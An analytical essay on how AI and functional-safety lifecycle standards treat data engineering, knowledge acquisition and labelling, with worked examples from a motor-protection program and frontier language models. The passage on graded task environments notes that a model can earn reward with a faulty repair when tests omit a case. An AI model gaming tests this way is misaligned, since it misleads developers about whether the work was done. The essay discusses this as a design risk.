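# Data and knowledge acquisition stages in AI lifecycle standards, and whether frontier training data can be managed as a safety artifact

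## Lifecycles, functional safety and training data

A lifecycle standard describes the work done on a system from the first idea to retirement. Engineers have had such standards for software and for larger systems for decades. A lifecycle standard for artificial intelligence has existed since 2023, and it adds knowledge acquisition and the collection, preparation and labelling of data, which the older standards do not describe. Functional safety, the engineering discipline behind machine guards and emergency shutdown systems, has its own lifecycle standard, IEC 61508, but none of its phases is named for this kind of work. Whether that gap matters depends on the role training data plays. A safety engineer can perhaps leave the data to the supplier if it is just raw material. But if it does the job that source code does in ordinary software, it should be subject to some equivalent of the controls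 that engineers apply to code. This would include even a pretraining corpus, the trillions of words and word fragments, largely from the web, from which a general-purpose model first learns.

### Phases and processes

The general standard for systems is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which engineers usually call 15288. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, publish it jointly with IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It serves mainly as a shared vocabulary. A company can build its procedures around it, a project can pick from those procedures, a buyer and a supplier can write it into a contract, and an assessor can score an organisation against it. It does not prescribe a development method or lifecycle model. The related standard for software, 12207, has the same process model. Its newest edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software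 engineering* (2026), came out in April 2026.

These documents are organised around processes. A process is a set of activities that turns inputs into outputs, with a stated purpose and a list of observable results, called outcomes. It is not tied to a particular point in a project. Verification, for example, can run on a requirements document in the second month and on the finished product in the third year, while risk management continues throughout. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 uses the word "stage" for a period of time, such as development, production or retirement. Stages often overlap, and an organisation runs whichever processes it needs in each.

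A phase in IEC 61508 is a step with required inputs, activities and outputs. The output of one phase is usually an input to the next, so a phase is partly defined by its place in the order. Teams can still go back, and Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points out that the text of the standard allows several passes between deciding the scope of an analysis and doing the analysis. But a team that skips a phase lacks the inputs it needs for the next one, whereas a team that runs a process late or twice may have done nothing wrong.

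The AI standard follows the process tradition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), number 5338, takes 15288 and 12207 and extends them to AI systems based on machine learning or on hand-built rules. The final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in August 2023 sorts the processes into generic ones, which are identical to those in the older standards, modified ones, and ones specific to AI. Counting the headings gives 30 processes in 15288 and 33 in 5338. The three extra are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. (A small oddity: ISO/IEC 5338 cites 12207 by date, so it still points to the 2017 edition.)

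5338 adds data processes to the AI lifecycle, though people often loosely call them "data stages". Phases and processes divide the same work differently, so the absence of a data phase from IEC 61508 does not by itself show that the work is absent, since it could be part of phases with other names.

### The IEC 61508 safety lifecycle

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly. IEC's introductory guide (2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is functional safety, but thicker insulation that survives the heat is not, although it protects against the same hazard. The general standard for such systems is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), and industry committees derive their own standards from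 it.

Its overall lifecycle has sixteen phases, which are easiest to follow through the guide's other example, a machine with a rotating blade behind a hinged cover that an operator lifts for cleaning. The engineers first describe the machine and its surroundings and decide how far the analysis will reach. In the hazard and risk analysis, they consider what the machine could do to someone with no protection in place, and find that a hand can reach a moving blade. Fowler complains that parts of the transport sector instead analyse mainly how the protection might fail. The engineers then specify that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. They allocate that requirement to an interlock, design and build it in the realisation phase, install it, and validate the result against the safety requirements. The next phases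 cover operation, maintenance and repair. If the machine is later modified, the team returns to whichever phase the change affects. The last phase is decommissioning.

IEC's order is strictest for functional safety requirements, which must be complete before anyone designs the system that will meet them. In AI development, design often begins before the requirements are complete, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 allows for this. It describes cycles of specification, prototype and refinement, in which requirements keep changing as the system encounters unforeseen situations.

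A safety integrity level (SIL) states how dependably a safety function has to work, on a scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time it is needed, and SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions in frequent or constant use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. IEC's guide gives the blade guard SIL 2. If operators lift the cover every day, that allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. The level applies to the safety function, not to any component, so the term "SIL 3 chip" is strictly speaking incorrect.

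Numbers like these suit hardware that wears out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. IEC concedes that in general nobody can put a probability on such systematic failures, so the standard lets a team claim it has reached the target for a given level if it has met all the requirements for that level. For software, then, a SIL is mostly a demand for rigour in how people specify, build, check and document it. A gap in a training set looks much more like a systematic fault than like a worn relay. If it is one, lifecycle records and checks are the natural place to look for a safeguard, because failure statistics won't provide one.

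The 2010 edition is still the published one. IEC closed the vote on a third edition on 13 November 2026. The third edition's scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Verification, validation and configuration management

Suppose a small program protects a motor. It reads a temperature sensor in the windings ten times a second and opens a relay if the reading reaches 130 °C. It consists of 300 lines of code and a settings file that holds the threshold, and it comes with one page of requirements.

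Verification means checking that a work product meets the requirements set for it. A reviewer compares the code with the requirements page, and a test feeds in readings of 129, 130 and 131 degrees and watches the relay. Validation means checking that the finished system does what its intended use needs. The engineers fit the program to a real motor, block the cooling fan and see whether the windings survive. A program that passes verification can still fail to protect the motor. If the sensor sits at the cool end of the winding, the insulation may burn while the reading is only 115 degrees, even though the code meets the requirement. More verification would not reveal this mistake, because it is in the requirement that the code is checked against.

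Neither check means much unless people know which version they checked. Configuration management takes care of that, through four activities.

- Identification: the team decides which work products to control and gives each a name and a version. For the motor program these are the source code, the settings file, the requirements page and the tests, and also the compiler, because a different compiler can turn the same source into a different program. A work product under this kind of control is a configuration item, and an approved, frozen version of one or more of them is a baseline.
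- Change control: an engineer who wants to raise the threshold to 140 degrees files a request, a colleague works out which requirements and tests the change touches, and someone with the authority to do so approves or refuses it.
- Status accounting: the team keeps a record of where everything stands. Version 1.3 runs in 200 motors, version 1.4 is in testing, and request 27 is still open.
- Audit: somebody independent takes the record, rebuilds the program from it and compares the result with what is actually in the motors.

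At 300 lines, all this takes very little work. Ordinary version-control software does most of the identification automatically by computing a hash of each file, a short string that in practice changes if any character in the file changes.

It is not obvious that a dataset can be a configuration item under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. The standard defines the term as an item or aggregation of "hardware, software, or both". Its introduction lists data separately from hardware and software among the elements of a system, and its examples of artefacts include requirements, models and source code but no dataset. The omission is probably unintentional, since the vocabulary comes from a time when the things worth controlling were machines, programs and the documents about them. Nothing stops a team from controlling its data anyway.

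### How a frontier model gets its data

Developers who describe their data work report roughly the same sequence of steps. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, collects billions of web pages. Many developers start with free snapshots from the nonprofit Common Crawl and add code repositories, books, scientific papers, licensed archives and crawls of their own. Extraction removes menus, adverts and markup and keeps the running text. Filtering then discards much of the text, often most of it. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, in the wrong language or from a blocked site, and small trained classifiers score the rest for quality.

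Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. Finding near-copies, such as one agency story on forty news sites under different headlines, requires comparing documents by the runs of words they share. Mixing sets the proportions of text from each source. For example, a team may want the model to see its encyclopedia text three times and its forum text once. Each of these steps is a program with settings, and changing a setting produces a different corpus from the same crawl, much as changing a compiler produces a different program from the same source code.

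Software then splits the mixture into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its numerical weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then adds example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks with an automatic reward, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. It has a large effect on the tone and refusals that users notice. A developer who controlled only the pretraining corpus would therefore leave some of the model's training material uncontrolled.

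Some developers state how much text went into pretraining. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including text that the company's earlier models extracted from PDF files or generated. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) gives about 40 trillion for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick, a larger model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 (2025) on 15.5 trillion. Reading Qwen3's training text at 250 words a minute, without breaks, would take one person something like 200,000 years. These figures count tokens used in training, which can exceed the amount of distinct text because some sources are repeated. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but developers of the strongest closed models seldom give a figure.

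An engineer wrote the line in the motor program that opens the relay at 130 degrees. Anyone on the team can find that line, read it and look up who last changed it. A trained model has no such line because its behaviour is "not programmed but is instead learned from the data", as the final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 puts it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, concludes that a model is wrong if its training data misses important cases.

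The parallel with code is inexact. An engineer can usually trace what one line of a small program does, but one document among billions may have no effect that anyone could find, and the model's behaviour also depends on its design and how the training ran. If data now induces much of the behaviour that engineers used to write, should developers still control and check it as they do code? That depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether anyone can identify and freeze a corpus of this size, whether anyone can check it against requirements, and whether we could infer anything about the trained model's behaviour from a corpus that passed.

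## What the AI lifecycle standards require for data

ISO/IEC 5338 has a separate process for data work, and an assessor could check whether a developer complies with it. The other international texts on the AI lifecycle are less strict. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that 5338 draws on, has no data stage. The OECD added a separate data phase to its lifecycle definition only in 2024. Two more ISO/IEC documents break data work into much smaller steps, but mostly as advice.

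### A new process for data, an old one for training

ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), classes processes as generic, modified or AI-specific. For a generic process, such as infrastructure management, it applies the clauses of the older standards on systems and software. A modified process keeps the old purpose, outcomes and tasks and adds a subclause of "AI-specific particularities". For human resource management, this subclause advises organisations to consider the skills of data scientists, data engineers and knowledge engineers. An AI-specific process has no direct basis in the older standards, so the committee wrote it from scratch.

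Some of the modified processes also deal with data. The older standards already describe how to acquire products and services, and ISO/IEC extends this to data, including the problems of cost, continuity of supply, and the rights and rules attached to the data. According to the text, contracting for datasets and accepting them is "very difficult to formalize". A company that buys a relay can test it against a data sheet and return it if it fails. It is less clear what makes a dataset defective, and one that was acceptable on delivery may no longer meet the system's requirements a year later.

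Under knowledge management, datasets and data preparation scripts should be treated like any other system element. This slightly narrows the gap in 15288, whose definition of a configuration item covers only hardware and software. But advice on keeping knowledge for reuse is much weaker than a rule on version control.

The status of these particularities is somewhat unclear. For most modified processes, the text states that there are no additional activities or tasks, then lists things that organisations should consider. In a Bureau of Indian Standards comment sheet, a reviewer of the Indian edition objected that the listed items clearly are activities and tasks. The committee's secretary replied that the content was fine but open to discussion. ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an assessor probably couldn't fail a company for ignoring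 most of the list.

Acquiring, updating and preparing data belong to a new process, AI data engineering. Training and tuning the model belong to the existing implementation process, or to maintenance if the team is retraining a model. Van der Veer (2024), in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard*, explains that model engineering did not need a separate process because it fits perfectly into implementation. Implementation turns a design into a working part of the system, and from a lifecycle point of view it makes little difference whether a programmer writes that part or a training run produces it.

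Data work has no such ready-made place. Traditional systems also use data, but mostly as input that the finished program processes or that testers feed into it. Their developers don't have to collect a large set of examples to build the program, or remove some later because they are out of date.

The boundary between the two processes is less clear for a language model. A developer could reasonably record the mixing of sources as either data preparation or a training setting, so an auditor who read only the data engineering records might miss it.

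### The nine outcomes of AI data engineering

Clause 6.4.8 of 5338 lists nine outcomes for the data engineering process. The reviewer in the Bureau of Indian Standards comment sheet reworded all nine for readability, but the secretary rejected the change because he or she considered the original fine. Since the reviewer classed the change as editorial, the rewording is a fair guide to the substance of the outcomes, though not to the standard's exact words.

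Suppose the makers of the motor program replace the fixed threshold of 130 °C with a model that predicts overheating from temperature readings, sound and thermal images. The nine outcomes would then look something like this:

1. The team identifies, samples and acquires the data it needs. This could be recordings from 200 motors, with a note on how the team chose them, so that a reader can see whether old motors and hot workshops are among them.
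2. The team prepares and formats training data, and validation data if the project needs any, and provides them to the model. The product is two sets of files in the same format. "Validation data" is an unfortunate name here. As ISO/IEC defines it in 22989, its use is to compare candidate models, which is quite different from validating the finished system on a real motor.
3. Test data are ready for testing or validation, for example recordings from 20 further motors that nobody used in training. The definition in 22989 keeps test data apart from both training and validation data. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024), which adapts the 5338 lifecycle to medical devices, also insists that verification data stay separate from training data. It recommends regular peer review of the training data alongside code review.
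4. The team has data that people can analyse by hand, to help them understand what they are working with. A few hundred recordings in the form of plots would do. An engineer who leafs through them might notice that one supplier's sensors report in Fahrenheit.
5. The team identifies any automated processes that extract, transform and load data. The product is an inventory of scripts, such as the nightly job that fetches new recordings, converts the units and writes the result to the training store.
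6. The team's handling of personal information complies with the law. If the maintenance logs contain technicians' names, the product might be a copy of the logs without the names and a record of why the company may keep it. Copyright does not appear in this outcome. Data rights come up in the acquisition process instead.
7. Metadata and similar artefacts make the data and the automated processes traceable, documented and maintainable, and support configuration management. For the motor this could be a manifest that gives each recording's motor, date and sensor and the version of the script that converted it.
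8. The team retires data on time. When the company stops supporting a type of motor, its recordings leave the training set, and a log shows when and why.
9. The team manages multi-modal data, meaning data of several kinds. Here it needs an index that links each thermal image to the sound and temperature at the same second.

The developer of a large language model would need the same nine products, and most of them carry over easily. Retirement is harder to apply, because deleting a page from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it.

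These outcomes determine which products must exist, but not how good the data must be. Recordings of a single motor in a cool room would satisfy the first outcome if the team had decided that this was the data it needed. The note on sampling would at least show an assessor that the team had collected no data from a hot workshop.

### ISO/IEC 22989 has no data stage

The stages that 5338 uses as its example come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), number 22989, which ISO offers free of charge. There are eight:

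- inception
- design and development
- verification and validation
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- continuous validation
- re-evaluation
- retirement

ISO/IEC 22989 treats data as a concept rather than a lifecycle stage, so 5338, 22989 and the OECD definition do not all add a data stage. 22989 has separate passages on training data and on validation and test data. Within the lifecycle, data work fits most naturally under design and development, since a team needs training data before it has a model to verify.

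The life cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989 may be too coarse for some purposes. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) starts from them but separates design from development and adds a "Data" stage, which holds the design choices about data and the information that later decisions depend on. The stages in 22989 are only an example, so developers can make the same changes.

The vocabulary is also dated. Its passages on machine learning cover supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, reinforcement and transfer learning, but not self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself, as in pretraining. A draft ISO/IEC amendment on generative AI would add that term, along with "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". National standards bodies finished voting on the draft on 17 November 2025, and the catalogue lists March 2027 as the publication date. ISO/IEC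 began work on a second amendment in October 2025. The edition that Slovenia's standards institute issued in July 2026 still has the 2022 ISO/IEC text, with corrections from December 2025.

### Two OECD wordings

The OECD defines the AI lifecycle to make recommendations about it. Its November 2023 definition, which CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, had four phases. The first, "design, data and models", covered planning and design, data collection and processing, and model building. The other three were verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A developer could complete the first phase without treating data as a separate piece of work.

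Six months later, OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) split that phase up. The new definition has seven phases. The second, "collect and process data", comes after planning and design and before building a model or adapting an existing one. Unlike the phases of IEC 61508, these have no required inputs or outputs. The OECD notes in both the old and new wordings that the phases often repeat and need not follow in order.

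The split has a practical effect, though perhaps a small one. The OECD calls on developers and operators to apply systematic risk management to each phase of the lifecycle. Because data has its own phase, a developer who follows that advice has to assess the risks of data collection separately from those of the design. In its 2024 text, the OECD also asks for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions", so that someone can later analyse the system's outputs or answer an inquiry. The amount required depends on the context and the state of the art, so a company could comply with a detailed manifest or, if it justified the choice well, a page of prose.

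The OECD definition includes adapting existing models, which matters for large language models. A company that trains a pretrained model further on its own documents has collected and processed only a tiny part of the data that shaped the model. The supplier has the rest, and the definition does not divide the duties between the company and the supplier.

### Finer steps in ISO/IEC 8183 and ISO/IEC 5259-4

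ISO/IEC 8183 describes the lifecycle of data, while the other texts mostly describe the lifecycle of the AI system. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Data Life Cycle Framework* (2024). Its ten stages are, in order, idea conception, business requirements, data planning, data acquisition, data preparation, model building, system deployment, system operation, data decommissioning and system decommissioning. The business requirements stage includes specifying the data requirements.

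In data planning, the team decides what data it needs, how much, from where and under what licence, and sets requirements for security, privacy, retention and "data safety". Data preparation has thirteen operations, and several, including labelling, have close counterparts in a language model's pipeline. Cleaning includes deduplication, resampling resembles the mixing of sources, and encoding covers the conversion of text into numbers. The team should update each dataset's provenance record whenever it changes the data. Keeping one record per dataset is manageable even for a huge corpus, whereas keeping a history for every web page would be much harder.

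Integrity verification, one of the thirteen operations, checks the overall integrity of a dataset using a process suited to the type of data. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it is more likely to suit structured and semi-structured data, because a database or formal catalogue already has a model of what it should contain. Running text from the web, which makes up most of a pretraining corpus, has no such model, so the operation closest to verification is least useful for that text.

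The decommissioning stage reaches further than one might expect. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a team may also need to retire the model if traces of the training data remain in it. Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, so read literally this could apply to nearly all of them. The sentence only raises the possibility, however, and doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw a model. (The text also gets its own numbering wrong at one point, sending new training data to "stage 3" and "stage 4" for acquisition and preparation, which are stages 4 and 5.)

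The 5259 series covers data quality, with separate parts for terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework, governance and visualisation. Part 4, the process framework, reached its final draft in March 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). It divides data work for machine learning into requirements, planning, acquisition, preparation, provisioning and decommissioning, and adds a detailed process for labelling. For reinforcement learning, preparation includes recording data, presumably because much of the data is generated only during training.

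The framework is a loop of planning, evaluation and improvement, with a further check on whether the process itself is sound. In the motor project, the team might require that at least 5% of the recordings come from motors with a blocked fan. The measure is the share of such recordings, and the target is at least 5%. If the first count is 3%, the team files a failure report, makes more recordings of motors with blocked fans and counts again. Once the share reaches 5%, the responsible person approves the data for use. ISO/IEC lists the plan, the requirements with their measures and targets, the measurement results, the failure reports and the approval among the framework's possible outcomes.

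This helps considerably in setting the level of data quality that the nine outcomes in 5338 leave open, but the organisation still has to choose that level. The series defines data quality as meeting the organisation's requirements for a specified context. A dataset that meets a 5% requirement therefore passes even if 5% is too low to teach the model what a blocked fan sounds like. Applying the definition also requires somebody to specify the context, which is much easier for a motor than for a model that people will use to write code, letters and medical summaries.

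### Who can conform to what

| Text | How finely it divides data work | Product it calls for | Can a developer conform to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) | One process with nine outcomes | Training and test data, an inventory of pipelines, metadata, retirement of old data | Yes, by carrying out every process or documenting why one is irrelevant |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Eight lifecycle stages, none for data | None | Not in its data work, because the text only supplies terms and concepts |
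| OECD wording of November 2023, in CR-online | Part of a phase shared with design and model building | None in the definition | No |
| OECD wording of 2024 | One phase of seven | Traceability of datasets, in no set form | It can follow the advice, but there is nothing to certify |
| ISO/IEC 8183 (2023), in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition | Ten stages, with thirteen operations in data preparation | Data requirements and provenance records | Hardly, because nearly everything is a "can" or a "should" |
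| ISO/IEC 5259-4 (final draft, 2024) | Six steps, plus a labelling process | Quality plan, targets, measurement results, approval | Indirectly, because it helps a developer meet the requirements in part 3 |

The conformance clause in ISO/IEC 5338 is fairly strict as written. A developer must carry out every process, activity and task the standard identifies, and must justify and document leaving out any that are not relevant to the system. A company that never retires data would therefore have to record why, and an assessor could disagree.

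Van der Veer describes ISO/IEC 5338 as a way to structure and improve lifecycle work, not as a standalone certification framework. In practice, conformance depends on somebody asking for it, most likely a buyer who demands it in a contract. Even such a contract may not cover the pretraining corpus, because ISO/IEC lets separate organisations own parts of the lifecycle, including data acquisition and provision. A buyer whose contract covers only the company that adapted the model would get the records for the adaptation data, but would need a similar obligation on the supplier to see anything about the original corpus.

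These duties change only slightly for safety-related systems. For AI systems in general, the measurement process in ISO/IEC 5338 recommends AI-specific measurements, such as the probability of an erroneous output, according to the text quoted in the Bureau of Indian Standards comment sheet. For safety-related systems, the developer "shall" consider these measurements but can still decide against using them. ISO/IEC 8183 has a more direct link to functional safety. Where an AI application falls under legal or public safety requirements, as in rail, aviation or nuclear power, a regulator may want assurance about the data. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows that assurance to be provided within a functional safety assessment.

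## Knowledge acquisition and labelling

ISO/IEC 5338 (clause 3.1) defines knowledge acquisition as locating, collecting and refining knowledge, then converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process further. According to a note, knowledge acquisition normally involves a knowledge engineer but is "also an important component of machine learning".

The process itself, in clause 6.4.7, has only three outcomes, which the Bureau of Indian Standards comment sheet quotes:

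- The team has identified the knowledge it needs to create the models.
- It has stored the knowledge it gathered.
- It can trace how it acquired that knowledge.

Suppose the team in the motor project identifies a need to know what overheating sounds like. It interviews a repair technician, who explains that a motor with a clogged fan changes pitch about ten minutes before it gets hot. The team stores the answer in an interview note with the technician's name and the date, so somebody can go back and ask if the rule turns out to be false for a new type of motor. Like the data outcomes, the three knowledge outcomes set no standard of quality, so a well-filed note of a mistaken belief would satisfy them all.

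### Rules from specialists

The knowledge-based systems in the definition, or expert systems, were programs that applied rules engineers had elicited from specialists. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) begins with one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from a breathing test. Its medical knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. One identifies a patient's obstructive disease as emphysema, with a weight of 0.9, if the obstruction and a second defect are each at least mild and two measures of lung volume reach set limits.

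The engineers extracted these rules, which no medical textbook contained, from a single specialist, using 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. They wrote each piece of knowledge as a rule, ran the program on more cases and showed the specialist the results. The gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the specialist agreed about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

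The engineers reused the reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system for infectious diseases, and replaced its medical rules with the new ones. Feigenbaum concluded from his group's work that a system's performance depends primarily on the specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily on the method of inference. If so, most of the effort of making an expert system correct goes into getting the knowledge right.

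Specialists often can't state what they know. Feigenbaum wrote that a specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and the engineer has to uncover the rest by watching the specialist work through many specific problems. This difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The chapter *learning linear causal models*, which traces the idea to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper, adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. Machine learning can avoid part of the problem, because engineers can collect cases with the specialist's answers and let a program find the pattern, instead of asking the specialist for rules.

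ISO/IEC 5338 keeps knowledge acquisition even for systems that learn from data, for two reasons. The standard also covers models that people build by hand from rules, and it states in clause 5.2 that both kinds of model need both data and knowledge. A rule-based model needs data for testing, and a learned model needs people who understand the setting in which it will operate and can help select and prepare the data. For example, the motor team has to know that fans clog before it can decide to record motors with clogged fans.

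The standard isn't entirely consistent about this. Clause 5.3 lists the key steps for each kind of model and includes knowledge acquisition only for rule-based models. A language model developer could cite that list to justify leaving the process out, since the conformance clause allows documented omissions. An assessor could cite clause 5.2 in response, and I think the assessor would have the better argument.

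### Where knowledge ends and data begins

ISO/IEC gives no explicit test for separating knowledge acquisition from data engineering, but the first outcome of knowledge acquisition suggests one. Work counts as knowledge acquisition if somebody decided beforehand what the system should know or do, in a form that another person can read and dispute, and as data engineering if the team only decided where to get examples. Not all the materials that go into a language model fit neatly into one category.

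A written specification of model behaviour is the easiest case. Some developers write a long document, sometimes called a constitution, about when the model should refuse, how it should express uncertainty and whose instructions take priority. People identified everything in it, and ordinary version control can store and trace it. But the developer usually has to turn the document into training examples, for instance by having a model grade answers against it, and those examples are data. They can be wrong even if the document is right, so the document and the examples need separate checks.

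Expert demonstrations combine knowledge acquisition with data acquisition. A physician who writes a good answer to a question about chest pain may ask about the left arm first without explaining why. Demonstrations can therefore capture some of the knowledge that experts can't state, but they leave no written rule to look up later. The developer's brief to the physician belongs to knowledge acquisition, and the physician's answers belong to the dataset.

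Preference judgments contain even less explicit knowledge. An annotator reads two answers and picks the better one, and the record may contain only that choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common errors in such data, including a bias towards longer answers and towards fluent but wrong ones. A model can learn from thousands of these choices that longer answers are better, although few of the annotators would have agreed with that rule.

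A graded task environment consists of a task for the model and a program that scores its attempts. For example, it might contain software with a bug and tests that the repaired version must pass. The tests closely resemble PUFF's rules, because somebody had to write down explicitly what counts as success. If the tests omit a case, the model can earn its reward with a faulty repair. The model's attempts are data that don't exist until training is under way.

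When another model generates the reference answers, the knowledge comes from that model instead of from an expert interviewed by engineers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4. An automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which produced a physiologically impossible value. In another, the code for a consciousness score counted one item twice. Some questions had no answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, but seven is too few to confirm the overall rate. The correct medical formulas already existed, so the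 failure was mostly in the step that ISO/IEC calls converting knowledge into a usable form. Tracing such a failure requires a record of which model generated which answer.

The web corpus fails the test. It contains far more knowledge than any expert system did, from drug doses to chess openings, but nobody at the developer identified that knowledge beforehand. The developer could truthfully say that it had identified a need for general knowledge of the world, but that wouldn't help anyone check whether the corpus explains correctly how to treat a burn. A web address shows where a page came from, but not how its writer knew what it says. The corpus therefore belongs to data engineering. PUFF's specialist could object to a rule before anyone relied on it, whereas a model learns from the corpus without any such review.

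### Labels as requirements

ISO/IEC places labelling under AI data engineering, next to gathering and pre-processing, although a label adds a human judgment to the data. If an annotator marks a message as harmful, training adjusts the model until it tends to give the same answer. The label is in effect a requirement for that one message, and the developer hopes the model will extend it sensibly to unlabelled messages. An engineer wrote the motor program's requirement once, as 130 °C, whereas a labelling project may involve hundreds of people writing a hundred thousand small requirements, mostly without thinking of them as requirements.

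The annotation guideline is the closest thing to a requirements document. For harmful messages, it would define harm, give examples of harmful and harmless messages, and settle difficult cases, such as a novelist asking how a poison works or a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a painkiller. Without a written rule for these cases, each annotator will use their own.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Knauss and Horkoff, 2025) studied how people in autonomous driving define and use such rules. It found five main difficulties: ambiguity, complex edge cases, evolving requirements, inconsistencies and limited resources. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) separates requirements on what to label, such as the exact classes, from requirements on how to label it, including quality assurance and changes to the guidelines. It traces recurring annotation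 errors to vague guidelines, missing domain knowledge and poor hand-offs along the supply chain. It also concludes that dedicated mechanisms for specifying annotation requirements are still missing. This gap matters because much of a model's behaviour may depend on those requirements.

Guidelines never cover everything, so careful projects also use adjudication. Two or more people label an item independently, and if they disagree, either the majority or a more senior person decides. A senior person can also give a reason for the decision, which a majority vote doesn't provide. The reason is often more useful than the label, because adding it to the guideline can settle similar items later.

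ISO/IEC published 5259-4, a data quality framework that includes a labelling process, in July 2024, and Europe adopted it unchanged in May 2025. In the final draft, the labelling process starts with specifications and participant roles, continues with tools and the creation and assignment of tasks, and ends with process control, quality checking and revision of the results. Starting with specifications makes sense because checkers need something to compare the labels with. The draft's general data quality principles also include protecting the health and well-being of annotators. This protection is important for people who read harmful messages all day, and tired annotators probably make worse labels.

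Two terms in the draft are useful for controlling labels. Stand-off annotation keeps labels in a separate document from the primary data, so a team can correct a label without changing the item. The acceptance quality limit comes from factory inspection, where an inspector checks a sample and rejects the whole batch if the sample has too many defects. A team could check 200 of 10,000 labels in the same way. Other defined terms, such as "bounding box" and "key-point", are for marking objects in images. The draft defines no term for choosing between two answers, so a developer would have to adapt the guidance for preference data.

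### What agreement between annotators measures

The simplest check on a guideline is to give two annotators the same items and count how often they agree. But they can agree fairly often by chance, particularly if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this.

Suppose two annotators label 100 messages, each marks 30 as harmful, and they agree on 80. The only way to get these totals is the following:

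| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: harmless | 10 | 60 |

If both had distributed their marks at random, they would both have said "harmful" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of messages and "harmless" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

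kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The annotators achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Their 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because, as the table shows, they agreed on only 20 of the 40 messages that at least one of them marked as harmful.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when harm is rare. Suppose each annotator marks 5 messages in 100 as harmful, and only one message is marked by both. They agree on 92 labels, so raw agreement is higher than before, but chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa drops to about 0.16. A developer who reported only the 92% would be hiding, perhaps unintentionally, that the guideline barely works for the harmful messages it is meant to identify.

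Kappa measures consistency between annotators, so two who follow the same bad guideline perfectly will score 1 even if their labels are wrong. A low score doesn't prove carelessness, since judgments in preference data vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its suggested remedies include guidelines for specific policies where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, calibration tasks, and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift.

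Better guidelines cannot resolve every case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the construction of preference data for reward models (models that score answers during post-training), reports that even trained annotators could not confidently judge some pairs. It argues that some preferences are inherently ill-defined or not universal. An adjudicator can still pick a winner for such a pair, but doing so means making policy on the developer's behalf, and the record should show that.

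### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the classic measurement of label errors. The researchers used models to flag labels that looked wrong in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a random sample for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. By this rule, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average.

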